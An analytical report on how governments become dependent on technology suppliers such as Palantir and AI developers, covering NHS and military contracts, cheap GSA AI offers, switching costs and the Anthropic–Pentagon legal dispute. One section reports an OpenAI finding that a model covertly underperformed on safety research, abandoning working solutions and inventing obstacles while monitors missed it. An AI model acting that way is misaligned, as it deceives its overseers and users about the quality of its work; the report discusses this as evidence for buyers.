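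Officials and campaigners also disagree about when to plan the exit. Thompson said the NHS could work out the risks of switching and how to do it only after it had chosen a new supplier. The Doctors' Association UK and its allies want a plan now, according to DAUK's *Palantir* (2026), and they have asked hospitals to stop expanding their use of the platform. Thompson is right that the final steps depend on who wins, but the NHS could list what it has built on Foundry before then, and bidders would need that list to name a sensible price.

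On the morning of the announcement, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs about how the firm would use the two years to position itself for future contracts (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). That is normal commercial behavior. Nobody at the June hearing described any threat by Palantir to withhold or reprice its service, so the NHS case so far shows dependence, but not leverage in the strict sense.

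### A ministry that built its own replacement

Gill cited Homes for Ukraine, the scheme that matched refugees with British hosts, as evidence when she told MPs that the government was not locked into Palantir. Palantir built the scheme's data system in 2022 and at first charged nothing. It then won two contracts worth £10 million without competition, and the government's chief commercial officer wrote to the firm objecting to its use of free work to "gain commercial advantage", as Tech Monitor reported. In 2023 the housing ministry planned to change suppliers because it expected better value elsewhere, but it stayed with Palantir after looking into the move, according to UKAuthority's *DLUHC retains Palantir as IT supplier for Homes for Ukraine programme*.

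The following summer, the ministry began to build its own system. MHCLG's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026), an account by the ministry's own team, says that staff had less than a year to build the software and move three years of sensitive records. They launched with only the features needed on the first day, moved the data in stages so they could check it repeatedly, and trained users in local councils over the summer. The ministry left its supplier in September 2025, and says it now saves millions of pounds a year and that users find the new system simpler.

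This is strong evidence that a public agency can rebuild a working Palantir system, including the workflows, and end up better off. It also suggests that agencies can overestimate the cost of leaving, since the ministry had backed away from the move a year earlier. But it was one scheme with one main purpose, and the team could draw on three years of research into its users' needs. The NHS contract covers up to 240 organizations. If each had to repeat even part of that work, the NHS would need far more engineers than a single ministry did, although much of the design could be shared.

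### Armed forces that bought more

While British health ministers were promising to depend less on Palantir, the US Army signed an agreement in August 2025 that lets it buy up to $10 billion of the company's software and services over as long as ten years. The agreement replaced 75 separate contracts and does not oblige the Army to spend the $10 billion. Combining its orders lets the Army get volume discounts and avoid paying resellers, which is how a large buyer should use its bargaining power. But the agreement also makes Palantir the easiest choice for the next project, because an office can order from an existing contract instead of running a competition.

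A year later the Pentagon gave Palantir up to $244 million of further work through sole-source awards, which are contracts given without competition. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reported that a memo had ordered agencies to find uses for the company's software but did not address the justifications that such awards require. A common platform can make sense, since commanders who use the same software can share what they see. But an office usually starts with a need and asks who can meet it. An order to find uses for one company's software reverses that process, and each new use makes the platform harder to leave.

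Britain's defense ministry signed a three-year agreement with Palantir in 2022, and in February 2026 a minister described the firm as a "strategic supplier" whose software supports operational planning, according to Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026).

The US Army has also sharply criticized a system that Palantir helped to build. In 2025 Palantir was on a team, led by the weapons company Anduril, that was developing a prototype network to connect soldiers, sensors and commanders. In an internal memo that September, the Army told officials to treat the prototype as a "black box" with a very high security risk. The Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. After the memo became public in October, the Army's chief information officer said the review had done its job by finding problems, which the team was fixing. Anduril called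 the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform.

These replies are plausible, because security reviews of early prototypes are supposed to find faults. The memo is still useful evidence of information asymmetry. The army had the system but, for a time, could not tell what the system was doing. The army discovered this because it employed people who could examine the software and were willing to record what they found.

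### People who have worked on both sides

Some of the people who know these platforms best have worked for both the supplier and its customers. Indra Joshi, who had led the NHS's work on AI, joined Palantir in 2022, while the NHS was preparing the competition for its data platform. Gregory Barbaccia spent about ten years at Palantir before becoming the US federal government's chief information officer in 2025. That June, the US Army made Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, a lieutenant colonel in a new reserve unit of technology executives who would advise it.

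At the June hearing, Coleman cited Financial Times reports that the health department's top civil servant had been an adviser to Carnall Farrar, a member of the winning consortium, at the time of the procurement. He asked whether some officials should stay out of the decision on the extension. Gill said that, as she understood it, none of the people he named had helped choose the supplier, and that officials must declare conflicts of interest.

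Such moves are not evidence of misconduct, and they can help the customer. A former Palantir engineer in government may know which features are hard to replace and which only look that way. They may also default to the tool they know. This is influence rather than leverage, but it could still affect how hard an agency looks for alternatives.

### Police forces and armies that left or refused

The New York Police Department left Palantir in 2017, replacing its software with a system the department had developed with IBM, BuzzFeed News reported. Nobody disputed that the police owned the raw data. The dispute was over the analysis officers had produced with the software, which is harder to move and which the department wanted in a form the new system could read. Palantir supplied a file but, according to the report, would not provide the means to translate it, because that would expose its intellectual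 property. The department went ahead anyway. The dispute could make leaving more expensive but couldn't prevent it, because the department had a working replacement before it gave up the old system.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, also stopped using Gotham after several years of using it to analyze terrorism cases.

The Swiss army turned Palantir down before adopting its software. The Swiss magazine Republik reported in December 2025 that an internal army evaluation had warned that American authorities might gain access to sensitive data and that the army would depend on Palantir's specialists to run the software. Palantir disputed the report. By refusing at that stage, the army avoided the difficulty of switching later but gave up whatever the software would have done for it. A country that expected to fight soon might weigh the two differently.

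German courts have limited how police may use data-analytics software but have not forced them to give it up. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in February 2023 that laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg gave police too much freedom to analyze personal data automatically. Hesse, which already used Palantir's Gotham, rewrote its law and kept the software. Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry signed a five-year contract with Palantir in March 2025, but the state parliament did not pass a law allowing police to use the product until November. Its members therefore debated whether to permit software that the state had already agreed to pay for.

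## Does AI make governments more or less dependent on suppliers?

The police forces and ministries that left Palantir were replacing software that changed little while they prepared its successor. Replacing an AI model is harder in some ways, because the agency may not know what the model does badly and the developer can change it at any time. It is easier in other ways, because several firms sell models of similar ability, prices are falling fast, and AI can do part of the work of switching.

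### A product that changes after the sale

An agency can often keep using ordinary software for years after newer versions come out. But most agencies use AI models over a network, and they lose access to a version when the developer retires it. Officials who have spent months checking how one version summarizes case notes must repeat much of that work when another version replaces it.

Officials can negotiate the wording of a usage policy, but they can't remove a value or a tendency to refuse that the model acquired in training, and the developer may struggle to remove it too. The same request can also produce different answers even when the model hasn't been updated. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that customers therefore need a layer of checking that older software did not require.

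Suppliers also learn about their customers when those customers use their models. When a model helps to write a customer's software, Klotz points out, an outside provider can see the requirements, the internal rules and the source code, which is more than a cloud host usually learns. Contracts can restrict what the provider does with this information. But even simple records of how much each office uses the product help the supplier in a negotiation, because it starts out knowing how heavily the agency relies on it. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, Gregory Barbaccia, then the federal government's chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected suppliers to base renewal prices partly on usage during their cheap introductory offers. He welcomed this as more transparent pricing.

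### The people who could do without the supplier

As AI takes over a task, the people who did it by hand retire or move to other work, and the agency loses its fallback. An agency also needs engineers who can judge a supplier's claims and build an alternative, and the US government lost many such engineers in 2025. On March 1 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, closed 18F, its in-house team of software engineers and designers. For a decade 18F had helped agencies build software and split large technology projects into smaller contracts. The White House had already turned a similar team, the US Digital Service, into the home of Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive. The Associated Press reported that about 40 of that team's staff lost their jobs in February and that 21 more resigned in protest.

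These cuts were part of a general reduction in the federal workforce, not a result of AI, but they came only months before agencies began receiving AI products almost free. The administration later set up a Tech Force to recruit engineers. FedScoop reported in November 2026 that the Tech Force had 500 engineers, about half the initial goal. Even excellent engineers may need years to learn how a benefits system works or where a software contract usually goes wrong.

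Local governments often had few staff with digital or data backgrounds. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals in Britain between June and August 2025, mainly using services for children with special educational needs as an example. One participant cited government figures showing that only 2 percent of local public-sector staff had a background in digital work or data, compared with 6 percent across the public sector. Another said councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors", because suppliers listened to their feedback but did not necessarily act on it promptly. A third described a small group of specialist firms that wanted to add their own AI to their products and charge councils for it.

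In that last case, AI extends an older form of lock-in. A council that keeps its case files in one firm's system may find it hard to use another firm's AI on them. Participants also said it was hard to prove that AI saved money, because the gains were usually hours saved rather than smaller budgets. A council that can't measure the benefit won't know how large a price rise to accept.

Lyu and colleagues found their participants through professional networks and personal referrals, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. Some councils, though, had built their own tools for particular groups of children, and participants said these usually suited local needs better than large firms' products.

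### What suppliers tell their customers

Governments can narrow the knowledge gap by questioning suppliers. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public bodies, has a standard factsheet with 23 open-ended questions for AI suppliers. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 completed factsheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers scored the answers on a three-point scale developed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit.

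Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 factsheets getting the top score. Only seven factsheets, or 18 percent, had a substantive answer on training data, while 10 got the middle score and 22 the lowest. Twenty-one factsheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those included a way of measuring performance. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. None of the reported results came from a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not use them to compare two products.

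Suppliers can have reasons for giving a poor answer other than hiding a poor product. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of factsheets, and many suppliers saw the form as a chance to advertise. They also worried about lawsuits and competitors. Some may tell a serious customer more in private, and an official described a supplier that became more open once it trusted the agency. Some suppliers answered by passing responsibility to third parties whose technology they used. In a long supply chain, the firm that signs the contract may not know the answer.

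A buyer that can't see inside a system can still try to correct its results. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges use early-warning systems to predict which students may not finish, so that advisers can contact them. The researchers used a research system instead of a commercial one, but imposed the limits that a supplier's contract typically sets. They could adjust the predictions but not change or retrain the model.

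Two of the six methods tried for making the predictions fairer widened a gap they were meant to close. Before these corrections, the calibrated system predicted success for 91.6 percent of international students and 75.6 percent of domestic ones. One method moved the figures to 92.1 and 71.3 percent because, as implemented, it gave extra help to the smallest group, and there were fewer international students. Another method brought two error measures for men and women closer together, but it also wrongly marked many more struggling students as on track, which would have kept them off any adviser's list. The share of struggling students marked this way rose from 56 to 84 percent among women and from 41 to 73 percent among men.

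Some of this was avoidable. The first method narrowed the gap when the researchers identified the disadvantaged group from the actual results instead of its size. A college with skilled analysts could have found that mistake without the supplier's help. But the correction moved errors from one group to another instead of removing them. The study also can't show how much better a college would do with full control of the model, because none of the six methods retrained it. Even a college that owned the model couldn't satisfy every measure of fairness at once, because some of them conflict mathematically.

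### When the developer does not know either

Procurement theory usually assumes that the supplier knows things the buyer doesn't, but AI adds cases in which the supplier may not know them either. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some AI safety research without revealing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as research to make AI more capable. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but the company's automated monitors mostly missed the behavior.

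An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. A customer who moved to the newer model for this kind of work would have got an unannounced drop in quality along with the improvements. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks but did not find the exact cause. It said that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, the model would arguably have been right to refuse openly.

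A customer who saw only the safety work would probably have concluded that the tasks were hard. OpenAI could tell otherwise because it had comparable work described in two ways and could grade both. An agency could make the same kind of comparison without access to the model's inner workings, but only for work it knows how to grade. A system that extracts dates from forms is fairly easy to grade, but there is no answer key for one that drafts policy options, and an expert may not notice that the best option is missing.

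OpenAI tested a narrow kind of research, so its finding can't be used to estimate how often, if ever, models hold back on government work. OpenAI also wasn't using the behavior as leverage, since it made no threat and had nothing obvious to gain. The main lesson for buyers is that a supplier may be wrong about quality even when its assurances are honest.

### Why the model is often the easiest part to replace

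A model can be easy to swap, even though it is hard to inspect. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models roughly tied on its index of many standard tests. Customers also use rival models in much the same way, by sending and receiving text. An engineer can often connect a program to a different model in an afternoon, whereas moving a hospital's workflows off Foundry means rebuilding them.

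Models with similar scores can still perform differently on a particular organization's work. Epoch's staff hand-graded models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and OpenAI's model averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's. An agency therefore needs to test a new model on its own cases before switching. Most of the expense may come from collecting a few hundred cases and agreeing on the right answers. The agency can reuse these cases and answers to test every later model, so its second switch should cost less than its first.

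Falling prices also help the buyer. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

Cheaper models reduce an agency's bill, but they do not by themselves make it easier to change suppliers. Suppose that, for the agency that would have to spend $24 million to change suppliers, the whole cost of the system, $40 million over four years, came from running a model. If that cost fell 13-fold, a rival could do the work for about $3 million, and the incumbent could charge at most about $27 million, down from $64 million. Nearly 90 percent of that smaller payment could be markup. The markup shrinks only if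 switching also gets cheaper. Agencies may also spend their savings on newer models and more ambitious uses, in which case the bill might not fall at all.

Open-weight models can free an agency from its supplier more fully. An agency that runs one on its own hardware can keep its usage records in-house and stay on the version it has tested, and the developer can't withdraw the model, alter it or raise its price. The best open-weight models trail the leading commercial ones by some months. That lag hardly matters for sorting letters if last year's models already did it well, but it may matter a lot for defending a network against attackers who use the newest tools. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which makes them an awkward choice for Western armed forces.

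If governments exclude open-source AI from their contracts, they give up the kind of model over which suppliers have least control. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms objected that a proposed contract clause might exclude such models.

### Can AI rebuild what a government has bought?

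It is harder to say whether AI can replace the software around the model. Klotz reports that by early 2026 the best coding agents could fix about 80 percent of the real software faults in a benchmark, compared with less than 14 percent for an early system in 2024. If software is cheap to write, a customer can build programs that it used to rent.

Klotz argues that building software with AI moves the customer's dependence from applications to infrastructure. A customer that builds its own program owns the code and controls the rules inside it, so no software company can take the program away at renewal. The customer still has to rent the AI model that writes and maintains the code, and usually the computers too. Klotz considers this dependence less binding because several providers offer comparable models and computing, and the code can move between them.

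Governments probably won't rush to build everything in-house. By a common rule of thumb, running and maintaining software accounts for 60 to 80 percent of its lifetime cost. At 70 percent, AI that wrote the first version for free would cut the total by only 30 percent. AI also reduces maintenance costs, but by less, since people still have to check the results and answer for failures. Software companies can use the same tools to improve their products, and they can add AI features that learn a customer's habits and make leaving harder. Klotz concludes that customers should mostly keep buying regulated and mission-critical systems, but build simple utilities and programs specific to their needs.

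This conceptual argument is about companies and applies only partly to governments. Companies buy regulated software partly because the seller can spread the cost of meeting the rules over many customers. A national benefits system may have only one customer, which weakens that reason for buying. But a defense agency that handles secret data has fewer computing providers to choose from than a company does, because only a few have the right accreditation. Its dependence on infrastructure could therefore constrain it more than Klotz expects.

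AI has a mixed effect on dependence on suppliers of old systems. Klotz lists complex migrations among the tasks that AI handles poorly, because old programs contain connections and rules that nobody wrote down. Horizon, with its outdated languages and scarce know-how, fits that description. Yet a model that can read and explain every line of an old program gives the customer some of the knowledge that only the supplier's engineers used to have. Coding agents have kept improving, so they will probably get better at this. But the model needs access to the code, and an agency that never bought the right to see or change its software may still need the supplier's permission.

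### The one-dollar offers

In 2025, four AI developers offered their products to US agencies for almost nothing through OneGov, GSA's program for buying technology for the whole government. GSA (2025) announced that August that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Agencies had been paying $191 a year for each user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so the annual price for an agency with 1,000 users fell from $191,000 to $1. The other offers were similar.

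| Product | Offer in 2025 | Terms by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Pay-per-use at 50% off, to the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | Pay-per-use at 40% off |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended twice, to February 28, 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | Original offer due to run to March 2027 |

FedScoop reported that, by May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under these AI offers and about 3.4 million people across government had access. The offers directly test the theory of cheap first contracts.

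Prices rose when the first offers ended. From October 2026, agencies pay for ChatGPT by the amount of text they send and receive, at half the usual rate. GSA says there is no minimum order, and FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI waived a monthly fee of $15 per user. Claude moved to the same kind of pricing with a 40 percent discount, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Gemini still costs 47 cents after a second extension, which Will (2026) reported in November in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

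The price had to rise from $1, since no firm could serve a whole department at that price for long. There would be stronger evidence of lock-in if suppliers charged existing users more than newcomers, but the published terms show no such surcharge. An agency that has never used ChatGPT gets the same 50 percent discount as one whose staff use it every day, and so do state, local and tribal governments. Competition may explain why the new terms are fairly generous. The original offers also have a more innocent possible explanation. Laura Stanton, GSA's acting head of acquisition, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase.

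The new prices are still hard to judge. At half price, an agency with 1,000 users would match its old bill of $191,000 once its usage reached $382,000 at the standard rate, or about $32 per user per month. Staff who ask a few questions a day may stay well below that level, while a few who run AI agents for hours could far exceed it. The analyst firm Gartner warns that suppliers' methods of counting usage are not transparent enough for customers to predict their costs. A percentage discount also protects an agency only if the standard rate stays reasonable.

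Lock-in can affect how an agency buys as well as what it pays. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would buy Claude without competing bids until it could hold a competition. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), the department had given Claude to its workforce only ten months earlier. The department argued in its notice that no other product could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarizing.

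Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice seemed to be an admission of dependence, and that the services it listed were fairly general. She had already argued that the cheap offers create dependence through habit rather than technology, and joked about how hard she would find it to delete the Claude account that holds her own projects. The notice may exaggerate the dependence, because an agency that wants to skip a competition has a reason to call a product irreplaceable. But the supplier still benefited from the existing deployment, because it could expect a contract without facing a rival.

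There is also evidence against lock-in at the same department. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began to move its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Officials can evidently replace the model inside a tool when they have a strong enough reason, but otherwise they may find it easier to renew a contract than to retrain thousands of people.

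So far, the offers support only part of the theory. Suppliers gave their products away and some users came to rely on them, but suppliers have not charged heavily for staying. It is too early to judge, since only two of the four offers have been replaced by new terms, both within the past few months. Modest renewal prices would not settle whether the theory is right either, as the Horizon extensions showed.

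### Which layers does AI make harder to leave?

A cheap model can lead an agency to adopt other products that are harder to leave, and this may matter more than the model's price. The Gemini offer included 20 percent off Google's cloud services, and the new ChatGPT agreement includes a discount on OpenAI's cybersecurity platform.

In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) identified computing, data, models and distribution as the points where large technology companies could hold back competitors, and expected the market to become less competitive. Competition between models has stayed strong since then, but a government that can choose among four models may still have to run all of them on the same cloud or reach them through the same data platform. The last column of the table is a judgment from the evidence above, since nobody has measured switching costs for each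 layer.

| Layer | How AI raises switching costs | How AI lowers them | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Staff habits and tests fit one version, and only the developer can retrain a closed model | Close rivals, similar connections, falling prices and open-weight substitutes | Lower where the agency can grade the work |
| Cloud | More work runs on the host's machines, discounts bundle products, and few hosts may handle secret data | Coding agents can adapt programs, and open-weight models can run on government hardware | Higher for secret work, uncertain elsewhere |
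| Data platform | Staff build AI agents on the platform's own data map and permissions | AI can help list workflows and rebuild them elsewhere | Higher unless the agency keeps engineers and rights to its code |
| Integrator | Each added model or agent brings new connections to maintain | AI can explain old code and write new connections | Lower for well-documented systems, little change for tangled old ones |

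## Who prevails when an AI supplier and a government disagree?

Palantir and Fujitsu seldom openly refused their public-sector customers anything. Anthropic openly refused the US government in February 2026, and the government responded by trying to exclude the company from all federal and military work. The dispute is the closest thing yet to a test of whether a government can drop an AI model that its armed forces already use.

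### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history, most of which neither side disputed. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with those two limits in place.

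In the fall of 2025, the two sides began negotiating over adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every AI services contract.

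Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too risky to use and too important to lose. The act, passed in 1950, lets the president make companies give priority to defense orders, but it is unclear whether it could force a company to supply a version of a product that it had never sold.

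Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company. On March 3 he formalized the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

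### How fast could the government replace Claude?

Civilian agencies cut off access within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. But blocking a chatbot is much easier than replacing it. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude and on March 2 told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

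The Pentagon expected to need longer, and in early March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. That is still quick compared with the years that the NHS and the Post Office have allowed for leaving their suppliers, and it fits the evidence that a model is often the easiest layer to replace. Rivals were also ready to step in, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

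The courts intervened before anyone could see how long replacing Claude would take. On March 26 Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the two designations. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that left contractors unable to use Claude on defense contracts. Yet National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* described reports that the administration was letting employees and contractors continue to use it. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, but Lin attributed this to her injunction. The 180 days therefore show how long the Pentagon thought it needed, and the actual time could be shorter or much longer.

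The ban also became narrower when government lawyers had to defend it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, the government lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for other customers under the designation before her. Contractors could even use it under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

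In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it that month. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so one arm of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model within two months of Hegseth's decision to exclude the company. This isn't necessarily lock-in, because an agency that could easily switch suppliers might still want the best available tool for finding security flaws. That gives a leading developer some bargaining power even over such a customer.

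The change's cost to the government is hard to estimate, and Lin gave no figure in her order. Trade associations told her that contractors were having to rebuild products that contained Claude, so some of the cost fell on them. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so by the company's estimate the wider measures threatened at least 20 times as much revenue as losing that agreement would. Most of the government's power over Anthropic therefore came from its influence over the company's other customers.

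The government still needed some cooperation from the firm it was expelling. Trump warned Anthropic to "be helpful during this phase out period" or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic did not attempt hold-up, which would have meant using the difficulty of switching suppliers to win better terms.

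### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The Pentagon's case began with a fear that Anthropic might disable the model or change how it behaved in the middle of a military operation. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, described this fear in a memo of March 2.

Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut before Lin, that it could not interfere with a model once it was installed. After handing a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To provide an update, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud hosts tested before use. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The government stopped arguing that the company could interfere with an installed model and turned to the risk that a future version might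 contain hidden changes.

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to this argument. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions and values into every version of its models, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Both courts had a point, because they considered different periods. Anthropic had very little control over the copy of Claude in use but a great deal over the next version. This power works more slowly than a remote switch, because an agency that dislikes the new version can keep using the old one while it looks for another supplier.

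### Two laws and two rulings

Lin decided the case under the first law on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit decided the one under the second on September 25. The laws look similar but define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
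| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Did the government retaliate against its speech? | Yes | No, in the majority's view |

Lin read the 2010 law as protecting against hidden sabotage, not against a supplier openly refusing a contract term. She also found serious faults in the procedure. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work without explaining which ones he had considered. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The government admitted that no statute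 allowed Hegseth to order contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The Pentagon had also become unsure whether Claude would work when needed, after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the record linked this to the January capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

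Lin treated both incidents as weak evidence. The refusals she discussed came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

Much of the second case concerned the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas took it to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so he focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a security risk, and that Anthropic's replacement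 would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument. If CCIA's members do start to avoid defense work, the Pentagon will have fewer substitutes the next time it wants to replace a supplier. Economists expect governments that treat suppliers opportunistically to end up with fewer of them, though trade groups have an obvious interest in predicting this.

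The two rulings are compatible on the definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict on free speech. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any government business, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Lin noted that the two limits had existed for years without trouble, and that nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

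The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both the final refusal and a public criticism. Michael's memo doesn't settle the question either. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, which supports the D.C. Circuit, and grew further when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin.

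Neither ruling is likely to be final. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The government also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

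### A veto over the military or a punishment for refusing a sale?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The rhetoric has a reasonable argument behind it. Elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, within the law, and Anthropic wanted to add its own conditions. Michael said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, and no commander would want to depend on that call. If every supplier wrote its own conditions, officers would also have to track a different set for each product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief on the government's side.

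At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. That suggests the dispute was largely about who sets the limits. If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the two limits would have done little to constrain it or protect the public, at least until a later administration had different plans.

Anthropic's supporters think the government punished the company for declining a sale. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier on the terms it wanted, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Instead, the government labeled Anthropic a danger to national security and tried to cut it off from firms that had nothing to do with the contract. Lin concluded that the purpose was to make a public example of the company.

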